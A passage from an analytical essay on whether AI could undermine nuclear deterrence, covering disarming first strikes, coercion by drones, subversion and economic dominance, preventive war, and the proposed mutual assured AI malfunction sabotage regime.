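The first school holds that any meaningful retaliation deters, so the relative size of the surviving forces hardly matters. If the United States destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, the other 10 per cent would still be enough to devastate the United States. Schelling and Jervis developed much of the thinking behind this view, and Jervis used it to criticise American war planning in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984). In 2016 the American scholars Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter applied similar reasoning to China, arguing that the United States should not try to limit the damage China could do, because the benefits would be small and the effort would make escalation more likely.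 Winter-Levy says this is the larger school among academics.

The second school favours damage limitation, destroying enough enemy weapons to reduce the harm of retaliation even if some survive. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Colin Gray and Keith Payne made an early case for it in "Victory Is Possible" (1980), and Matthew Kroenig made a more recent one in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). Lieber and Press have made much of the technical case that such attacks are becoming easier.

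Damage limitation has long been US policy. In the 1960s the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, publicly judged American forces by their ability to destroy Soviet society, but war plans continued to aim many weapons at Soviet forces. In 2013 the Obama administration's guidance on nuclear planning still required "significant counterforce capabilities" and rejected relying on threats to cities.

A government that expects to lose two cities in a nuclear war, rather than twenty, could bargain differently. The highest risk of nuclear war a state should accept in a crisis is *V/L*, its stake in the dispute divided by its loss in such a war. Cutting *L* from twenty cities to two therefore lets it accept ten times the risk. If its rival knows this, the state's threats become more believable, including those made on behalf of an ally.

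The first school can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. *V* is small in most disputes, so *V/L* may be tiny even when *L* is the loss of two cities. The reduction in *L* is also only a forecast by planners who have never fought a nuclear war.

The value of destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal also depends on the target. Russia has about 1,596 warheads deployed on land-based and submarine missiles, so destroying 90 per cent would leave about 160. An attacker would have to destroy about 99.9 per cent to leave two. China's whole stockpile is about 620 warheads, so destroying 90 per cent would leave 62. But only about 34 of those are thought to be deployed, and a surprise attack that destroyed 90 per cent of the 34 would leave three or four ready to fire. The case for damage limitation is therefore much stronger against China's current forces than against Russia's, and it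 weakens as China puts more warheads on its missiles.

How much damage is unacceptable cannot be calculated. Winter-Levy calls it a political question whose answer depends on the stakes and on who is in charge. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments, and countries already at war, may be more willing to lose a city or two.

### An attack that nobody can rehearse

A government could test parts of its system in peacetime, for example by comparing an AI's predictions of where launchers were with spies' reports or intercepted signals. But to be 95 per cent confident that the predictions were right at least 99 per cent of the time, it would need to check about 300 of them and find no errors. For 99.9 per cent, it would need to check about 3,000.

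Over several years, a secret programme might manage to check the capability against the rival's peacetime behaviour, which would reduce some of the uncertainty. But those checks could not show where the rival's launchers would go in a war, or whether hundreds of weapons would arrive on time against submarines, launchers and silos at once. Simulations could not answer these questions either, because they would include only what the attacker already knew.

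Realistic practice could be dangerous. Under its 2024 deterrence policy, Russia might use nuclear weapons if an attack on important state or military infrastructure would disrupt its nuclear response. An attacker caught testing its cyber weapons on Russia's command network might meet that condition before it was ready to strike.

### Believing the machine

Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. The president might doubt the claim, or believe it and still not be sure enough to attack.

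A government would have good reason to doubt such a capability, because a system cannot count launchers it has never detected. Estimates of even the most closely watched arsenals have wide margins of error. For years the US government estimated that Russia had between 1,000 and 2,000 shorter-range nuclear warheads. Lalwani adds that to be certain where the weapons are, a government would have to be certain it had seen through every countermeasure, and the target may be using AI to deceive it.

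An AI system's advice is also hard to check. Erica Lonergan, a political scientist at Columbia University, points out that even the engineers who build generative models struggle to trace how a model reached a conclusion (Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*). A general can examine a satellite photograph of a truck-mounted launcher, but not a probability that combines thousands of faint signals, so the evidence for a submarine's position would be harder to accept than the evidence for a truck's.

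People have overruled such systems before. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for a missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and reported a malfunction. According to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, a retaliatory strike would otherwise have been almost certain.

Petrov distrusted a warning of an attack he had no wish to answer, but a leader who already wanted to strike might welcome a confident assessment from an AI system. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq after its intelligence agencies reported, with high confidence, hidden weapons that did not exist. An AI system that had been right for years about troop movements and missile tests might earn even more trust than those agencies had. Doubt about the system is therefore a weaker safeguard than the lack of a rehearsal for the strike,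 because leaders can lose that doubt as the system builds a good record.

### Fallout, climate and the norm against nuclear use

A disarming strike could harm the attacker even if nobody fired back. Wind can carry fallout across borders, including to allies and to foreign troops based near the target. Smoke from burning cities could also rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight and ruin harvests. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine could kill more than two billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

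These estimates assume that cities burn and that much of the soot rises high enough to stay aloft. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would rise that high, with little effect on the global climate. An attack on remote silos would also set fewer cities on fire than either study assumes. Fallout would be more certain, because destroying silos with standard high-yield nuclear warheads means exploding the warheads near the ground, which throws up large amounts of radioactive dust.

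Accurate low-yield weapons would avoid most of this fallout, but not if the attacker had to bombard whole areas to catch mobile launchers. Environmental damage is therefore a stronger restraint on attacking a dispersed arsenal than on attacking one still in its silos and garrisons.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this, because the United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies that had none. In her view, leaders came to see nuclear use as something a civilised state does not do. Pimpale lists this norm among the six obstacles an attacker must overcome.

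Public opinion may do little to protect the norm against using nuclear weapons. In a survey experiment published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. A majority approved of a nuclear attack that would kill two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. People may answer a survey less carefully than a president orders an attack, but the result suggests voters would not necessarily restrain a leader who promised a quick victory.

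The norm would probably matter most to the officials who had to plan and carry out the attack. Some might resign, leak the plan or refuse. Kristensen and colleagues note that in Russia, an order from the president is believed to need the signature of either the defence minister or the chief of the general staff. A ruler who had chosen both men for their loyalty would face less resistance.

### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

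The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, but it did not use them to disarm or conquer its rival. Winter-Levy says that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a pre-emptive nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. He takes this as evidence that a state may not use every advantage it has.

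American leaders also had practical reasons for restraint. According to declassified figures, the United States had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Few of its bombers could carry them. Its armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to around 1.5 million by 1947, and the public wanted the troops home. Western planners believed the Soviet army had about 175 divisions, although many were below full strength, and feared it could overrun Western Europe.

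In May 1949 a committee led by the US Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The United States therefore had a nuclear monopoly but could not win a war quickly. A future state that could destroy a rival's arsenal in an hour would be in a very different position.

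In one respect, though, the American nuclear monopoly is a harder test of restraint than any future case. The Soviet Union could not strike American cities with nuclear weapons, so American leaders did not have to worry that a submarine would survive a first strike and retaliate. They also had a reason to act before the monopoly ended, although American intelligence thought it would probably last until 1953.

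The 1950s are a better comparison because a strike had a more realistic chance of success. The American stockpile grew to more than 18,000 warheads by 1960, which ended the shortage of bombs, and Pimpale thinks the United States could briefly have disarmed the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower's government considered preventive war and formally rejected it in 1954, which gives the argument from restraint a second case.

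Both cases involve the same democracy, within fifteen years of a world war. They show that a government can hold a great nuclear advantage and not use it, but they are weak evidence of how another government would behave, particularly one whose leader answered to nobody.

### Superiority without a strike

A state might not need to strike. Pimpale argues that a country able to disarm its rivals could credibly threaten to win almost any war, which would give it enormous leverage "even if nuclear weapons are never used". In the longer version of his argument, the leading state openly builds up its forces until the other side sees that it could not survive a nuclear war and gives in without a fight. A cautious president's doubts would then matter less, because the threat works if the rival's leaders think an attack might succeed.

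To threaten a rival with such a capability, the leading state would first have to convince the rival that it was real. This is difficult when the advantage rests on software, and Lonergan notes that the secrecy and opacity of AI make it hard to display as a threat. A government could prove that it was tracking a rival's submarines by sending the rival a list of their positions, but the rival would then know to change their routes, search for the source of the leak and deploy more decoys. Satellites and interceptors are easier to display, but also easier for the rival to prepare against.

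The threat would also have to come with a believable promise to spare the target if it complied, which Schelling held was necessary for coercion to work. A state that surrendered its deterrent, or accepted that it no longer had one, would have no protection against further demands. Its leaders might accept a high risk of war instead, especially if the first demand threatened their hold on power.

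The American nuclear monopoly also offers some evidence. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin although it had no nuclear weapons. The United States responded by sending B-29 bombers to Britain to hint at an atomic attack, although these particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, by which time an airlift had shown that the city could hold out. American nuclear superiority may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, but it did not stop him from starting the crisis or make him end it quickly.

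Studies of later crises have reached different conclusions. Kroenig found in 2013 that, in confrontations between nuclear states, the one with more warheads was more likely to get its way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 coercive threats and found that nuclear states were no better than others at forcing concessions. Neither study can settle what would happen if one state could disarm another, because there are so few historical examples, and all of them are disputed.

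Much would depend on whether both governments believed that the one leading in AI could win a nuclear war. If both did, the weaker one might concede. If only the leading government did, it would press harder in a crisis, expecting its rival to back down, while the rival stood firm because it trusted its submarines to survive an attack.

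## Could an AI-leading state dominate nuclear powers without disarming them?

An AI-leading state that could not find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines might still win without giving the rival a reason to fire. It could invade with drones and bet that nobody would start a nuclear war over machines. It could take over the rival's government from within, or grow so rich that resisting it would do the rival too much harm. The rival's nuclear weapons would still work, but its leaders might never see a good moment to use them.

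### Small wars between nuclear powers

The theory behind these scenarios is the stability-instability paradox. Mutual assured destruction makes smaller wars less risky to start, because each side expects the other to stop short of nuclear weapons. *Threading the Needle* (2025), a study of crises between nuclear powers, explains how a state can exploit this by winning a quick, limited victory with conventional forces, so that its rival must either accept the loss or escalate and risk nuclear war.

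India and Pakistan fought such a war in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops secretly crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts 8 to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory, above a road that supplied Indian forces. Pakistan's generals seem to have expected that India could not retake the peaks and would not dare to widen the war. India counterattacked but kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the line. By 4 July it had recaptured the key heights, and Pakistan announced it would withdraw. Nearly a thousand soldiers died, by the two sides' own counts.

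India could not repeat this success. After gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001, it mobilised more than 500,000 troops and demanded that Pakistan hand over twenty suspects and stop supporting insurgents. Pakistan never handed over the suspects. India had threatened force but had no quick, limited way to use it. One retired admiral wrote that the armed forces had no helicopter able to fly low over rough ground on a dark night. Seizing even small areas of Pakistan would have taken at least four to six weeks.

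*Threading the Needle* identifies 13 demands that one nuclear power made of another while threatening a limited conventional victory. The five that worked all came from states with a limited military option that was likely to succeed and a strong second strike to discourage escalation. The sample is small and depends on one researcher's classification of disputed cases, but it suggests that AI could make such threats more effective by creating new limited options. Accurate, fast-moving drones might have given India the option it lacked in 2002, and a state with a large lead in AI might have such options against many rivals.

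However, the demands in these cases were narrow. India wanted Pakistani troops back behind the line, and the United States wanted Soviet missiles out of Cuba. None of the 13 demands required a nuclear power to give up its independence.

### Many small steps

An attacker could try to reach a large goal through a series of small demands, a tactic known as salami-slicing. Between 2013 and 2016, China built about 13 square kilometres of artificial land on seven reefs in the South China Sea and later added runways and missiles. The United States objected and sent warships past the reefs, but no single step in the construction was worth a war with a nuclear power.

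A government might accept up to a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war to keep its independence. If an attacker divides that stake into twenty equal demands, resisting each one, considered separately, justifies a risk of only 0.5 per cent. The government may therefore give in every time and lose its independence.

But if the defending state recognises the first demand as the start of a series, it is resisting all twenty and can justify the full 10 per cent immediately. Governments announce red lines for this reason. The attacker also takes a new risk with each demand. If every demand carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, twenty of them would carry a 33 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰).

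*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that predicts nuclear states without strong AI will eventually lose their independence, describes how the United States might use this approach against China over Taiwan. The United States would gradually build up overwhelming conventional forces while using propaganda to convince China's elite that a war would end in humiliation. Untraceable automated attacks might also slow China's industry and military research. The essay admits that it is hard to predict when a leader will decide that a demand has gone too far, because this can depend on domestic politics or even personal honour. The attacker's AI would have to predict or manipulate that decision correctly every time.

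The reefs also mattered little to the United States. Small steps toward a rival's capital or nuclear bases are much harder to disguise.

### Calling the bluff with drones

Amodei raises a more direct possibility in a footnote to his essay. An attacker might send a drone swarm with a substantial chance of conquering a nuclear-armed country, and bet that the country would not respond with nuclear weapons. If the defender fired, the attacker would fire back, and millions of people would die on both sides. The defender's leaders could decide that it was better to surrender, since their country might then lose its independence but keep its cities.

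Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as a model for how an AI-leading state could conquer its rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he notes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and argues that a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can be decisive. He predicts that superintelligence could produce decades of military progress very quickly. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. According to *Threading the Needle*, the political scientist Barry Posen argued that the United States could have beaten a nuclear-armed Iraq too, but only by restricting its operations. A war limited in this way could have driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, but it could not have conquered Iraq.

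This distinction weakens the bluff-calling argument. A state can reassure a nuclear rival by fighting in a small area, avoiding nuclear bases, using few forces and finishing quickly. A swarm large enough to conquer a country might finish quickly, but it would not meet the other three conditions.

Nuclear states have also planned for overwhelming conventional attacks. During the Cold War, NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet forces were overrunning Western Europe. Pakistan has built short-range nuclear missiles to deter an Indian invasion. Russia's 2024 deterrence policy lists a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border among the conditions for possible nuclear use.

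The defender would have options other than surrendering or destroying the attacker's cities. For example, it could fire a small nuclear weapon at the ships or remote bases launching the drones. If machines made up most of the force, the strike might kill few people, so leaders might find it easier to order. The attacker would then have to decide whether to risk its own cities for the conquest.

Whether that threat works depends partly on the attacker's arsenal. In 1961 the Soviet Union could have overrun West Berlin, but it dropped its ultimatum after President Kennedy made clear that he might fight a nuclear war over the city. The Soviet Union then had only four operational launch sites for intercontinental missiles, so it had good reason to fear escalation. A future AI-leading state with hundreds of secure missiles might be harder to frighten. It could more plausibly call a defender's bluff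 in a dispute over an ally or a border region, where the defender has less at stake, than in an invasion of the defender's homeland.

### Attacks that drew no nuclear response

Non-nuclear states have attacked nuclear powers several times without suffering nuclear retaliation. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months.

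On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force directly. It smuggled 117 small drones into the country in lorries and launched them at several air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Each drone had its own human pilot, working remotely. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, some of them bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones.

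Russia did not use nuclear weapons when Ukraine destroyed some of its bombers, despite having warned about attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response. This shows that a nuclear power may tolerate much more than its official policy implies. The attack also showed that cheap drones can reach valuable targets deep inside a very large country. Autonomous drones would not each need a pilot, so an attacker could strike far more bases at once.

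But the raid did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, because only about one in nine of its deployed warheads is for bombers. Ukraine was not trying to conquer Russia. The raid was over within hours and did not make Russia end the war. In all these cases the nuclear power held back, which shows that the attack fell below its threshold for using nuclear weapons, but not how far below.

### Taking over from within

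An attacker could avoid the threshold by changing who governs the target. Amodei thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough. AI could identify officials vulnerable to bribery or blackmail, tailor messages to them and support friendly politicians. No army would cross the border, and possibly nobody would know which country was responsible. If the plan worked, the nuclear weapons would pass intact to a government that did not want to use them against the attacker.

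Hungary lost its independence in small political steps while the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Communists won just 17 per cent of the vote in November 1945, but they controlled the police. They split the larger parties, drove out the prime minister in 1947 and absorbed the Social Democrats in 1948. By May 1949 voters had only one list of candidates. The United States could not usefully respond to any of these steps with nuclear weapons. However, Soviet troops occupied Hungary throughout, and an outside power trying to subvert Russia or China would have no occupying troops there.

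AI can already change people's minds in experiments, but manipulating a government is much harder. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively expects very advanced AI to be good at manipulating people who have no AI help. It also expects leaders with trusted AI advisers to be much better protected, because those advisers could expose false claims. A country that could not build such an adviser would have to get one from abroad and trust the supplier.

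Of the three routes, subversion is the hardest to deter with nuclear weapons, because the target may not notice an attack. But there is very little evidence that it could work against a major nuclear power. An autocracy has a small ruling circle, so an attacker would have fewer people to influence, but the security services watch those people closely. Democracies are more open to foreign propaganda, but a foreign power would have to keep its allies in office despite elections, court cases and investigations by a free press.

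### Outgrowing a nuclear rival

The economic route could in principle involve no hostile act at all. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which describes itself as speculative, argues that AI and robots would let a country turn its output directly into more labour. More labour would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster. In its simplest model, an economy that starts at size *Y*₀ reaches this size after time *t*:

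Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here *k* is a constant that sets how strongly growth speeds up. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and another with 40 per cent. When the first has grown tenfold, the second has grown only two and a half times, and the first bloc's share is 86 per cent. Once the first has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent.

A country needs more than half of world output for this to work, because otherwise the other countries could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought suggests that an increase in its share like Britain's during the industrial revolution could raise it to about 70 per cent, and that the United States and its allies together already have more than half.

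The main obstacle is that rivals can buy, steal or imitate new technology more cheaply than the leader can invent it. To stop them, the leader would have to prevent its own companies from selling their best products abroad, even though those sales would make the country richer. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. RAND reports that some expect early leads in AGI to erode as rivals catch up, while others think a leader could entrench itself permanently.

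Even complete economic dominance might not make a nuclear power obey. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but little ability to force it to do anything it strongly opposes. In Forethought's scenario, the leading country would produce 99 per cent of world output. Its economy would be 99 times the size of a rival's that produced the rest, which is about a tenth of the advantage the United States and South Korea already have over North Korea.

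The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's at market exchange rates, but only about four times after adjusting for lower Russian prices. Those lower prices matter more when a government is paying its own soldiers and factories. Western sanctions imposed after the 2022 invasion did not make Russia withdraw from Ukraine.

Winter-Levy calls the record of using sanctions, information operations and cyberattacks to coerce nuclear states "extremely mixed, to put it very generously". A richer opponent can inflict more harm on a government that resists, but it cannot easily make that government care less about its survival or territory.

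These cases do not rule out a slower decline. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes Russia as vulnerable because it can barely compete in AI. Its oil and other exports might lose their value, leaving nuclear threats as its only important source of influence. The essay compares this to the Soviet Union, where the cost of the arms race contributed to political collapse. It says smaller nuclear states would be even easier to dominate, partly because many depend on imports. It predicts that China would hold out because it has its own AI industry.

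The Soviet example supports only part of this argument. Tens of thousands of nuclear warheads did not stop the Soviet Union from breaking up in 1991, but the United States did not gain control of Moscow, and Russia kept enough nuclear weapons to resist American pressure later. North Korea is a poor example of vulnerability through trade, because China, which accounts for more than 90 per cent of its foreign trade, did not stop it from building a nuclear arsenal. Economic superiority could shrink a nuclear power's influence abroad and might help bring down its government, but there is little evidence that it would let an outsider choose the next government.

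### Would robots have won in Vietnam or Afghanistan?

The United States also failed to control two opponents that had no nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy cites Vietnam and the Taliban as evidence that technological dominance does not reliably produce political dominance. The United States lost about 58,000 military personnel in Vietnam and about 2,400 in Afghanistan, and its enemies took power in both countries.

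Amodei's scenario removes one reason for those defeats. An army of autonomous machines would lose no soldiers, so voters might tolerate a much longer occupation. But casualties do not fully explain why the United States left Afghanistan. No American died in combat there between February 2020, when Washington agreed to withdraw, and the bombing at Kabul airport in August 2021. By then the war had cost about $2 trillion, and successive presidents no longer thought it worth continuing.

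Occupying Russia or China would also take more people than any foreign army could supply, but a country with automated factories might build that many autonomous machines. American counterinsurgency doctrine in 2006 recommended at least 20 soldiers or police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For Afghanistan's population of about 30 million, that meant 600,000, while the American force peaked at around 100,000. The same ratio would require about 2.9 million for Russia and 28 million for China.

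The strongest argument that robots would perform differently from human soldiers comes from the end of the Afghan war. The Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police on paper, but many surrendered or went home as the Taliban advanced. Robots would not become demoralized or make deals with the enemy. They would still need to tell insurgents from civilians, which American forces often could not do, though AI surveillance might help.

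An occupier that wanted a friendly, productive country would need some local cooperation, which machines could not guarantee. One that cared only about preventing resistance would need much less. The American failures in Vietnam and Afghanistan are therefore weak evidence that a ruthless state with a large autonomous army would fail too. But unlike Russia and China, neither country could threaten American cities. An attacker would have to invade Russia or China before occupying it, and a government about to lose its country would have the most reason to use its nuclear weapons.

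## Could fear of losing the deterrent start a war?

A government that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may go to war before that happens. If its leaders expect a rival's AI to expose their submarines and launchers within five years, they have a reason to act now, while the weapons can still deter an attack. They have that reason even if the forecast is wrong, so the technical obstacles to a disarming first strike only partly protect against this kind of war.

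### Acting on a forecast

In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that the United States was pulling ahead and might attack, although it was not planning to. According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the KGB ran a computer model that expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet officials regarded 60 per cent as safe and 40 per cent as dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45 per cent. The KGB told its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack, and during a NATO exercise in November 1983 Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert.

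AI could give leaders similar fears. Chinese researchers already warn that American AI might help find China's missiles. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) expects AI to track mobile missiles, submarines and even groups of leaders by combining sensors in space with drones, computer vision and hacked phones. A government may not be able to find out whether its rival can do this. Bracken also thinks that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter. A leader who agreed with him would have less reason to panic.

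According to a summary in Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* (2025) concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for government advisers, because officials who hear nothing about powerful AI cannot prepare for it, but those who expect it to transform the balance of power may be readier to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also attributes the danger to expectations, specifically that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

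### Protecting the arsenal

The safest response for a government that fears losing its deterrent is to make its arsenal harder to destroy. It can add decoys, which carry almost no risk of accident, or extra warheads, which carry some because crews have to move, maintain and guard them. The US Defense Department has acknowledged 32 serious accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. The larger problem is that rivals may build more warheads in return. Kimball writes that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to expand their deployed strategic forces and to field "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars.

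Dispersal is much faster than building warheads, but it puts weapons in less protected places. During the Cold War the United States kept some armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. In 1966 one of them collided with its refueling plane over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium. Another bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, and the United States then ended the flights. Dispersal can also alarm a rival, which may see by satellite that launchers are leaving their garrisons but cannot tell whether they are going to hide or to attack.

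Launch on warning makes a false alarm far more dangerous. In November 1979 American warning centres mistook a training scenario on their own computers for a large Soviet attack. A faulty chip produced another false warning in June 1980. In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase.

Suppose a state that relies on launch on warning has one serious false alarm every ten years, and its leaders would launch in response one time in a hundred. Three such states would have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one mistaken launch over 30 years (1 − 0.999⁹⁰). If fear of a disarming strike made leaders three times as likely to believe an alarm, the chance would rise to about 24 per cent (1 − 0.997⁹⁰). These rates are invented, but they show that fear can raise the risk of nuclear war even if warning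 systems do not get worse. A government worried about cyberattack might also mistake a broken sensor for the start of a war.

Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to leave leaders less time for judgement and to present them with lists of options that leave out less violent solutions. He wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A state that thinks its missiles might not survive would find this hardest to accept.

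A state that fears losing its leaders or its communications can authorise commanders to launch nuclear weapons without further orders, as President Eisenhower did for some American officers in the 1950s. An attacker can no longer prevent retaliation by cutting off the capital, but a mistake by one officer can start a nuclear war. In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo and no contact with Moscow. By some accounts its captain thought that war had begun and wanted to fire, until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

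### The threat of sabotage

A government could instead try to stop its rival's AI from improving. The best-known proposal of this kind is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) present it partly as a description of the current situation, because they think the leading AI states can already sabotage each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

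"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with sole control of superintelligence could overturn the nuclear balance and do as it liked with its rivals. If the state lost control of the system, its rivals would still be in danger. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or fail. The paper considers fully automated AI research the most likely route to superintelligence. It describes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if they sped up overall progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

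The other main premise is that attacking an AI project is much easier than protecting it. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could strike before the work was finished. A government that understood this would expect to lose any project that seriously frightened its rivals, so it would have less reason to start one.

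The threat begins with spying and becomes more violent if the rival carries on.

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and hacking their devices |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling its training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
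| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

*Adapted from Hendrycks and colleagues.*

Hendrycks and colleagues think the arrangement needs careful maintenance. Each side must know the steps in advance, so that it does not mistake the sabotage of a data centre for the start of a general war. Only governments that respond to threats rationally should have large numbers of advanced chips. Data centres should be far from cities, and states should agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Inspections must be thorough enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service. AI inspectors might do this by examining code on site and reporting only whether the project complied. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to allow time for better arrangements, not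 to last for decades.

### Would a rival know when to act?

A threat of sabotage can deter only if both sides can tell what would trigger it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, David Abecassis considers unclear triggers the proposal's main weakness. A model that programs well will also be useful for AI research, even if nobody designed it for that. Developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities and possible uses from a distance.

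METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard it could be to estimate how much an AI company's progress has sped up. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could give only a wide range. A spy agency would probably know less, and it might have to decide whether to recommend an attack.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis points out that using threats to obtain them is circular. A state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it cannot detect, and it needs inspections to detect that activity. It could instead threaten targets unrelated to AI, but this looks more like blackmail than defence.

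Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a huge fleet of AI systems independently building the next generation of AI would be a clear enough red line. Abecassis worries that such a fleet could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest it would take months to years. But people may disagree about when research has become fully automated. AI's share of the work could grow a little every month, and a developer could keep a few human researchers on in name only so that it never crossed the line.

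Hendrycks and Khoja add that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have hinted that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. But the United States could wait to see how bad such an attack was before responding. The case for MAIM is that waiting may be fatal, so a government would have to act on a guess about what its rival was about to achieve.

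### Would sabotage work, and where would it stop?

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can resume from the last good one. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. If saboteurs disabled the same share of a developer's chips, a one-year training programme would take about six weeks longer (1 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 1.12). In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never stopped them.

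Physical attacks would do more damage but would need to hit many more places. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks the threat of attack could encourage a race, because a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. In 2025 he and two colleagues, including Iskander Rehman, also objected that a state would lose its AI project whether it obeyed the threat and gave the project up or carried on and had it sabotaged. Since the loss is about the same, the state may as well carry on and hope to succeed.

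Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and it might choose less alarming methods to avoid an attack. They stress that frontier AI depends on data centres whose size and heat make them hard to hide, on laboratories with weak security, and on chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. The point about supply chains is the strongest, because a state could cut off new chips without finding every data centre. But this would do little to stop a rival that already had enough chips to finish its project.

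The RAND researchers' most serious concern is escalation. They predict a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other so anxiously that it could easily misread what it sees. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that agreed steps reduce it. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They are right that governments would be tempted to attack even without a doctrine like MAIM. But a public commitment to attack under certain conditions also pressures leaders to follow through, even when they have poor evidence that those conditions have been met.

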